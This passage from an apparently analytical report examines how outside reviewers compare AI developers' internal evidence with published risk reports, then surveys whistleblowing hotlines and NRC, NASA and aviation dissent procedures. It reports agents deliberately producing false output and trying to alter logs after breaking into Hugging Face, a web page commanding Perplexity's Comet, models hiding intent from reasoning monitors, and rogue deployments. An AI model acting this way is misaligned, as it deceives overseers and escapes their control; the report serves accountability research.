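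Developers also know about a flaw once an outsider has reported it to them. Staufer and colleagues found security incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 agents. In Perplexity's Comet, for example, researchers showed that a malicious web page could give commands to the agent. An audit could record when each developer learned of such flaws and check whether and when they appeared in its documentation. This method would miss flaws that only employees have seen. Finding those requires reading the company's internal test records.

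## Reviews that compare internal evidence with the published report

A few reviewers have read both a developer's internal evidence and the text it published. Most of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and most of their reviews concern one developer, Anthropic. The reviews cover severe risks, such as a model sabotaging safety research, rather than everyday faults, but they show how a company's account can change when someone can check it.

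### A wrong answer on a checklist

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial risk report, which concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes two reviews published with the risk report, one by an internal team and one by METR. Both groups accepted the conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

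According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including that training had not put pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then miss them.

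Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR did not accuse anyone of lying. The people who filled in the checklist probably hadn't heard about a detail of the training that other staff knew or could look up. A member of the public reading the report would have had no way to ask for those details.

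An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were not in the published version. Bowman and colleagues add that the exercise led Anthropic to change how it trains models so that their reasoning is easier to monitor.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but a single interview is weak reassurance. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew of a discrepancy, the chance of missing it would be 90% with one interview and about 21% with fifteen (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

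### Redacted passages and facts that never reached the page

METR assessed the redactions in the pilot report on four points:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic had removed technical details about its training methods, data filtering and internal research, and marked each removal. METR thought the redactions were reasonable but asked for a summary of one important piece of evidence, Anthropic's grounds for ruling out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. It did not publish the estimate, and METR couldn't directly verify it.

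METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) used the same four tests on a report about Claude Opus 4.6 and covered five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection", although one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. It had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR suggested adding operational security to the label. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These complaints are small, but the labels matter because readers have nothing else by which to judge a redaction.

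Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not review whether those answers belonged in the report. This left a larger gap than the redactions did. Two of the answers described flaws in the evidence. In one, Anthropic said that its automatic scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. In the other, it said that there were problems with its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than its published score indicated.

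After hearing about the second flaw, METR worried slightly less about the model but slightly more about the other experiments in the report. Anthropic had little reason to hide this flaw, since it made the model look more dangerous than it was. More likely, nobody had gone back to correct the text. The report had no redaction mark to alert readers to the flaw, and they learned of it only because METR included it in the review.

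METR dropped or softened some objections because of what Anthropic told it privately. Readers can tell that this happened but often can't see the evidence that persuaded METR.

By the time METR published, Anthropic had also revised its report. METR reviewed both versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is better than in the pilot, where readers saw 12 issues and learned from a footnote that there had been 23. If reviewers publish only their comments on the corrected text, a company that needed many corrections will look as careful as one that needed none.

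### A weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research and development and thereby help cause a catastrophe. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

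METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The small sample matters much more than this mistake. If all 16 people had answered "no" and were a random sample of a large staff, the share of all staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. METR also criticised the wording of the survey and cited its own earlier research, which found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

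METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had found limits to the model's abilities and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

Anthropic's conclusion held up, but a reader in February had no good reason to be confident in it. This will matter with later models, because a survey that can't establish that a weak model is safe won't reveal the danger of a strong one, and a company that relies on it again may reach the wrong conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in response.

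### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's most direct comparison of private and public text concerns Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

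Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such progress and AI is plausibly the cause. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to this threshold. Similarly, a developer that measures a failure rate of 1.97% can truthfully promise customers that it is "below 2%".

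METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted text, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold by November.

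On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the staff who did the study.

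The public can't check much of METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

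Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could lead other companies to speed up too, adding to the danger METR was there to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, and also called the details commercially sensitive. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

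A reader who isn't a competitor could see the evidence without these problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary for getting any report and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

### A rating corrected six months later

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the February rating to low because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its safety filters.

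The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended only for internal use switched off the bioweapon filters on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The setting also switched off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker from getting hired.

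Anthropic then had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

An outside reviewer could easily have missed this gap too, because in February Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. A reviewer who compared the report with the company's internal risk analysis would have found that the two agreed. Such a comparison can reveal problems a company knows about and hasn't published, but usually not problems it has overlooked. Anthropic wrote that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

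Anthropic openly revised the old rating, which let readers see that it had been wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would reveal all of them. This praise presumes, as Mowshowitz says, that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst mistakes.

Corrections can also make a company look better. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Before the change, the summary had overstated the risk to anyone who read only that part of the card.

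### A Claude model searches the company's messages

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from very low to low. Before publishing the report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and the published report devotes about two pages to the result.

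The Next Web reports that the model began by pointing out its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data, but this had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
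- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. The model thought the company could have published an abstract version.

It also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the rating.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report without doing so, perhaps partly because of its six-month deadline for a new report. Readers received a section that Anthropic agreed was incomplete, though printing the criticisms beside it was much better than leaving them out.

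When METR reviewed the same section in October, it had less evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they read only the internal version of the report. The Claude model could look for facts that had never appeared in any draft, such as the failed scan and the faulty test that METR had found in March. It could also search far more messages than a person could read.

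The three criticisms don't remove Anthropic's conflict of interest, since the company trained the reviewing model, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. They show that the model reported some faults, but not that it reported everything it found. The model could also search only written records, so it would miss a fault that a tester mentioned to a colleague only in conversation. Staff who know that a model reads their messages may also write less.

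A company that uses its own model as a reviewer could measure how thorough the model is by removing, say, ten documented problems from a draft and counting how many it notices. If it notices nine, a favourable review is some evidence that the report leaves little out. A model from another developer would have less of a conflict of interest, but few companies would let a competitor's model read their internal messages.

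### Who has the last word

METR's agreements with companies have varied considerably, sometimes within a few weeks. For the pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed no text. The terms for the November reports were better.

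For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about monitoring. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. The companies decided which non-public facts the report could include, but had no right to approve the report.

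| Review | What the reviewers could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, private answers, one staff interview outside the official replies | Review it before publication; made no changes |
| METR, four developers, early 2026 | Internal models and private information | Withhold or anonymise non-public facts, but not approve the report |
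| METR, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| METR, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public facts, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

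Anthropic had the strongest editorial rights over the October review, which it could have blocked, but it changed nothing of substance. In November its rights were narrower, yet it removed most of the key evidence. This is probably because METR had seen more confidential material by then. A reviewer who has read only the report has little confidential information to reveal. As reviewers get more access, companies will want to redact more, so a high number of redactions can be a sign of a thorough review.

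METR explained in the four-company report that it relies on good working relationships with the companies and therefore set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It said it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted them. Each decision is reasonable, but together they make the published account somewhat more favorable to the companies than the private one.

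METR takes no payment for this work, so the pressure comes from its need for access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It also announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts their number at six. The financial rules don't address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. A contract guaranteeing several years of access, whatever the evaluator published, would address it better.

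### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) states that neither nonprofit took payment.

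The investigators reached their own conclusions but had much less control over what they examined. OpenAI had limited them to the period from July 7 to 13. Under the agreement, they did not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published and had no role in confirming its claims. Checking the company's timeline of early warnings was outside their remit, though readers who heard that two outside groups had investigated the incident might assume they had done so.

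Greenblatt disclosed these limits prominently. A narrow scope helps in a short investigation because a few people can read a week of records properly. But the company chose the week. It would be fairer to let the investigators take a small random sample from the months before and after, to check whether the review covered the right period.

The investigators also found that more than 96 of the records, over 7%, contained false output that agents had deliberately produced, for instance by pretending to run one command while running another. All the cases they saw were easy to spot, and although some agents tried to alter the original records for that week, the investigators saw none succeed. This is a new problem for anyone who compares reports with internal records. Reviewers who treat a company's logs as the truth will increasingly have to ask whether a model could have changed them.

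### Developers that nobody reviews

Each of these reviews needed the company's consent. Suppose five of ten developers write careful risk reports and five write careless ones. If four of the careful developers but only one of the careless ones agree to a review, 20% of the reviewed reports will be careless, compared with 50% of all the reports.

The four-company pilot made selection even easier. METR first wrote a private report for each participant, and a participant could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. A developer could therefore have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn without readers knowing it had taken part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

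Developers also behave differently when they expect a reviewer. The pilot found 23 issues in a report that Anthropic had volunteered for inspection and wanted to get right. A report that no outsider will compare with the evidence may well have more issues.

Selection can also make companies that allow these reviews look worse. Anthropic made most of the errors described here, including the wrong checklist answer, the miscounted survey and the sentence about a factor of two, but it was also the subject of most of the reviews. A buyer who compared developers by the number of documented errors would favour those that had never let outside reviewers see their internal evidence.

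Reviewers could reduce the problem by publishing a list of every developer they had approached, with the date and the answer, so that readers could see who had refused. Someone other than management could also order the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not yet done so.

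## Records of whistleblowing, hotlines and formal dissent procedures

Employees see some of a developer's internal evidence every day, while outside reviewers can see it only with the developer's permission. Over decades, regulators, airlines and large companies have built channels for employees to report suspected problems. Researchers have used records from these channels to study who speaks up, whether anyone responds, and what happens to employees after they report.

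### Deciding to report

In 1985, the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as the disclosure of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" by current or former members of an organisation to anyone who may be able to act. The definition is widely used, and the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada quotes it in *The Sound of Silence*. Under this definition, a tester who reports such a practice to a vice president is a whistleblower, just like one who goes to a newspaper. A fault in a model, such as a speech model playing a phantom jingle, is not in itself a wrongful practice, but a manager's order to leave the jingle out of test reports may be illegitimate.

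Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as a series of decisions. The observer first decides whether what they saw is wrong. They next consider how serious it is, whether they know whom to tell, whether telling would help, and whether they could cope with the consequences. The organisation then decides whether to stop the practice and how to treat the person who reported it. Testers may often not get past the first decision, because a manager who calls a fault minor could well be right.

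In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Some of the research asked people whether they would report wrongdoing, and some looked at whether they did. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intentions than to actions, probably because answering a hypothetical question doesn't put anyone's job at risk. If a developer asks its staff whether they would report a concealed fault, their answers may therefore not predict what they would do. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) noted that researchers had repeated this concern since 2005 but had done little to test it.

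Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also concluded that the setting may be the best predictor of retaliation. If so, companies can act to reduce retaliation, because they have more control over the setting than over their employees' personalities.

### Employees who exposed large frauds

After a large fraud becomes public, researchers can often trace who exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) did this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* for reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 draft, they credited employees with 19% of the discoveries, more than industry regulators (16%), auditors (14%), the media (14%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (6%), which regulates US financial markets.

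Dyck and colleagues found that people were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases. Under US law, people who expose certain frauds against the government receive a share of the money recovered, and these rewards seemed to increase detection without bringing more frivolous lawsuits. Most known limitations of AI models don't involve defrauding the government, so a tester who reports one can't usually expect such a payment.

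Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consultancy, quotes a finding from the draft that 82% of identified employee whistleblowers alleged that they lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. It adds that several employees at each company knew at least part of what was happening, so others had kept quiet.

The 82% is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary report, because a fraud that a company stopped after someone told a manager may never have become public. A 2011 survey of US workers, summarised by the CFA Institute and also based on self-reports, included such cases. Out of every 1,000 workers, 450 had observed wrongdoing, and about 293 of them had reported it. About 64 of those who reported (22%) said they had suffered retaliation. Of the 157 who had not reported, 72 gave fear of retaliation as the reason.

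### Why more hotline reports can be a good sign

Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. Most large companies offer a hotline by telephone, web form or both.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal whistleblowing systems, which withheld the text of the reports. Companies that received more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller.

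In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch reported figures from an earlier draft. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

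Internal reports could prevent lawsuits by leading managers to fix problems. Suppose two companies each have 100 problems, and each unfixed problem has a 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit. Employees report 40 problems at the first company and 10 at the second, and managers fix all of them. The first company can expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 lawsuits and the second 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, even though the second received fewer reports.

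The same pattern could appear if the first company were better run. Companies with weak governance or signs of earnings management in their accounts used their hotlines less, so good management might explain both the reports and the absence of lawsuits. Stubben and Welch controlled for related variables, but they couldn't control for everything that makes a company well run. On the other hand, companies with more wrongdoing should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would make hotlines look harmful. The data showed fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports, so hotlines probably do help, but a company shouldn't expect a 20% saving just from promoting its hotline more. It could get better evidence by promoting the hotline in a randomly chosen half of its offices.

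Managers don't always want more hotline reports. Stubben and Welch write in an article published by NAVEX Global (2018) that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees about the hotline. Executives may also worry that each report creates a record that a court could later demand.

Hotlines are also poorly suited to technical faults. Personnel matters such as harassment made up 54.9% of the reports in the 2020 study, while accounting, the reason for the legal requirement, made up 0.7%. Business integrity accounted for 15.7%, misuse of company assets for 11.8% and workplace safety for 8.1%. A scheme to mislead customers would fall under business integrity, but none of these categories fits an engineer's concern that colleagues have underestimated a failure rate, and a tester who reported a technical fault might have to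 explain it to someone in human resources.

### Test reports to nearly 250 companies

A hotline can also receive few reports because it doesn't work. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested whether hotlines work by sending questions about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies, chosen at random from 685 large US companies. An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the method. Each company was due to receive four anonymous questions over two months, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes asked for guidance on something that might be about to happen, because companies rarely tell people who report past events how they responded.

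Soltes found that a fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that rejected messages or a link to the wrong web page. Some of these companies may have had another route that worked, so the share that an employee could not reach at all was probably smaller. The sample may also make hotlines in general look more reliable than they are, since large companies are more likely to have a compliance department.

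More than 90% of the companies responded within two weeks, so the common suspicion that companies set up hotlines only for show seems exaggerated. But a reply doesn't establish that anyone would have investigated. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who found more than seven hotline calls over two years about the same theft scheme. ADT lost over $100,000, and the manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

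A report can also lose its meaning when someone else writes it down. Soltes had planned to test telephone hotlines as well, but found in a pilot that the written version of a report depended too much on who took the call. One company's line cut off after 11 minutes on the first attempt and after 13 on the second. A written form is safer for reporting a technical fault, where the difference between "once in 300 calls" and "occasionally" matters.

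Thirteen percent of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. These companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations or predicted weaknesses in their internal controls. They may want fewer reports, or may find it easier to investigate a complaint when they can ask questions of the person who filed it.

Soltes cites an SEC figure that 83% of those who reported to the agency's whistleblower programme had already raised the matter inside their company. The figure doesn't show how often internal reports fail, because an employee whose company fixes the problem has little reason to contact the SEC.

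An AI company could cheaply copy Soltes's test by having an outsider report an invented fault every few months and check whether the report reached the right person with its details intact.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles dissent

When two engineers disagree about whether a fault is serious, neither has necessarily done anything wrong, so they need a procedure for judging evidence more than one for investigating misconduct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, has one of the most detailed. It calls a formal objection to an established position a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) sets out the steps in its rules for staff:

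1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position. Nobody has to keep a record of these talks.
2. If the talks fail, the employee fills in a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, the consequences of ignoring it and a proposed alternative. A programme manager has 10 business days to screen the form and must explain any rejection. The programme manager may take another 10 to try to broker an agreement.
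3. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three people, within 10 business days. One normally comes from a list supplied by the employee. Panel members should not have authority over the employee and, as far as possible, should not have helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it. The panel then has 75 business days to report, and should ignore the employee's motives and qualifications.
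5. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision within 30 business days and explains it in writing. The panel's advice is not binding.
6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director. The goal for an appeal decision is 77 business days.

Once the case is over, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, and managers decide whether to release it and what to redact.

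These steps protect the content of an objection unusually well. The agreed summary makes it harder for the panel to replace the employee's question with an easier one. On appeal, the executive director receives the original form, the panel's report and the decision. By contrast, the Challenger engineers' objection never reached the senior officials who could have stopped the launch.

The person who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute, which limits the procedure's independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* also points out that the employee chooses only one of the three panel members, which is not a majority. An employee who loses must still carry out any work the decision requires.

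The whole process is also slow. Its targets add up to 227 business days (135 + 15 + 77), or about eleven months, and the agency treats them as goals that managers can extend. An AI company may have replaced the model by then. The NRC has a separate non-concurrence process, in which someone who helped write or review a draft can object before it becomes final. That process would suit a model card better, since a tester could attach a written objection while there was still time to change the card.

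### Few cases and persistent fear

Two cases show how long the process can take. NRC records include a 2008 objection to how the agency planned to close a long-running safety issue. The programme manager forwarded it on October 16, the panel reported the following March 19, and the office director replied in late May, just over seven months after the objection was forwarded. In a 2017 case described by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the panel reported on June 5, the director decided on June 28, and the agency published the documents on July 21.

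In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) inferred from the agency's case numbers that staff file fewer than a dozen such cases a year. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal agency review, Harrison (2018) noted that the NRC makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. Staff settle many disagreements without filing a form, and nobody counts those. Harrison therefore argued that a rise or fall in the number of cases doesn't measure how well the procedure works.

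Staff surveys are more informative. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisals that compiles many of them. In 1994, only 25% of respondents thought the climate for using the dissent procedure was favourable, and some called filing an objection "suicidal to your career". The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with little change after 2009.

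In the 2015 survey, about 62% of staff said they would be willing to use the formal procedures. But about a third thought using them harmed a career and about half didn't know, leaving roughly one in six who thought it did no harm. Many of the willing staff were therefore unsure whether filing an objection was safe, and some might change their minds when they had a real one. About 15% said they would not use the procedures, and 82% of them cited fear of negative consequences as the reason.

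It is unclear how often the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) punishes people who file objections. Some reported that they had received lower performance ratings, been reassigned or been shunned by colleagues. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower ratings immediately after using the non-concurrence process, but couldn't show that using it had caused the lower ratings. NRC officials counted about five reports of reprisal in three years, while 20% of staff had heard of someone receiving a negative reaction within the past year. Both figures could be right, because many people can hear about the same case. But the officials also acknowledged that staff may be afraid to report reprisals and that the agency had no central record of them.

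The NRC surveyed the people who had filed objections but redacted the results, saying the group was small enough for respondents to be identified. Lochbaum obtained an unredacted page and worked out that about nine people had answered in 2013. In 2016 every respondent, possibly only one person, reported negative consequences. Lochbaum concluded that the NRC had a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for a workplace where fear of speaking up affects several people. The internal study found the evidence inconclusive. The large staff surveys support Lochbaum's claim that fear was widespread, but the surveys of filers were too small to show much about how often that fear was justified.

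Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the concerns about delay but could not confirm or refute the others. The agency has since added the attempt at a quick agreement, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced nuclear power, still recommended faster handling and more ways to settle disputes early.

### NASA after the loss of Columbia

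On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of foam had damaged the wing during launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this decision wrong but never sent it to those managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements to an authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA's technical authorities for engineering, safety and health are now separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and have their own funding. A project manager needs the relevant authority's agreement to waive a technical requirement. A similar rule at an AI company might prevent the person in charge of a launch from deleting a limitation from the model card without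 the consent of somebody outside the product team.

NASA also created a procedure for formal dissent. An engineer can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. If the engineer dissents formally, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. They present this together to the next level of both programme and technical management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

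The joint document gives a senior manager both arguments at once, whereas the NRC's decision-maker has to wait for a panel's report. But a junior engineer may find it intimidating to draft it with the manager they are challenging, and could soften the objection. Harrison reports that NASA also accepts differing views anonymously and has an ombudsman, an official who helps to resolve disputes informally. NASA measured whether its system worked only through questions in its safety culture surveys.

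The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two crews in the first 113 missions. At that rate, the chance of losing no crew in the next 22 would have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about 68%.

### A reporting system run by an outsider

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

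The FAA invited pilots to report errors in return for limited immunity from penalties, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf.

A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a written account. Analysts read it, call the writer if they need more detail, and remove anything that could identify the writer. They return the part of the form with the writer's name as proof of submission. If the account describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can act. They also put a selection of the anonymised reports in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who wrote them, except for crimes and accidents. If it learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it will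 normally waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over 1.5 million reports. Immunity gives people a personal reason to file, so many reports concern their own mistakes. The total therefore can't measure how often such mistakes happen. NASA can warn others about a hazard but can't order anyone to fix it.

An equivalent for AI would let testers at one developer describe a fault, or a failed safeguard, without naming themselves or their employer. Other developers could then look for the same problem in their own models. Anthropic found its three test incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, much as TWA might have acted on United's near miss. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a detailed account of an unusual fault could reveal which company it came from.

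### How the channels compare

Company hotlines vary, so their column describes common practice.

| Feature | Company hotline | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Usually an outside vendor, then the legal, audit or personnel department | A programme manager, then a panel | The next level of programme and technical management | NASA analysts, outside the FAA |
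| Does the original text survive? | Usually on a web form, less reliably by phone | Yes, it goes to the appeal official too | Each side approves its part of a joint document | Analysts remove identifying details |
| Who must answer, and when? | The company sets its own deadline | The office head or a deputy, with a goal of 135 business days | The next level of management, with no fixed number of days | Nobody has to send a decision |
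| Appeal | Often none | One, with a goal of 77 business days | Level by level to the head of NASA | None |
| Publication | Rare | On request, if managers agree | Not routine | Selected reports, without names |
| Protection of the reporter | Often anonymity, plus rules against retaliation | A ban on reprisals, and a manager can file on the employee's behalf | Rules against reprisals, and separate funding for technical authorities | Removal of names and limited immunity |

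Of these features, protecting the reporter's identity has the best evidence, which comes from the randomised answers in the Bangladeshi garment survey. Such protection might help a hotline for technical faults less than it helped that survey, which was about harassment.

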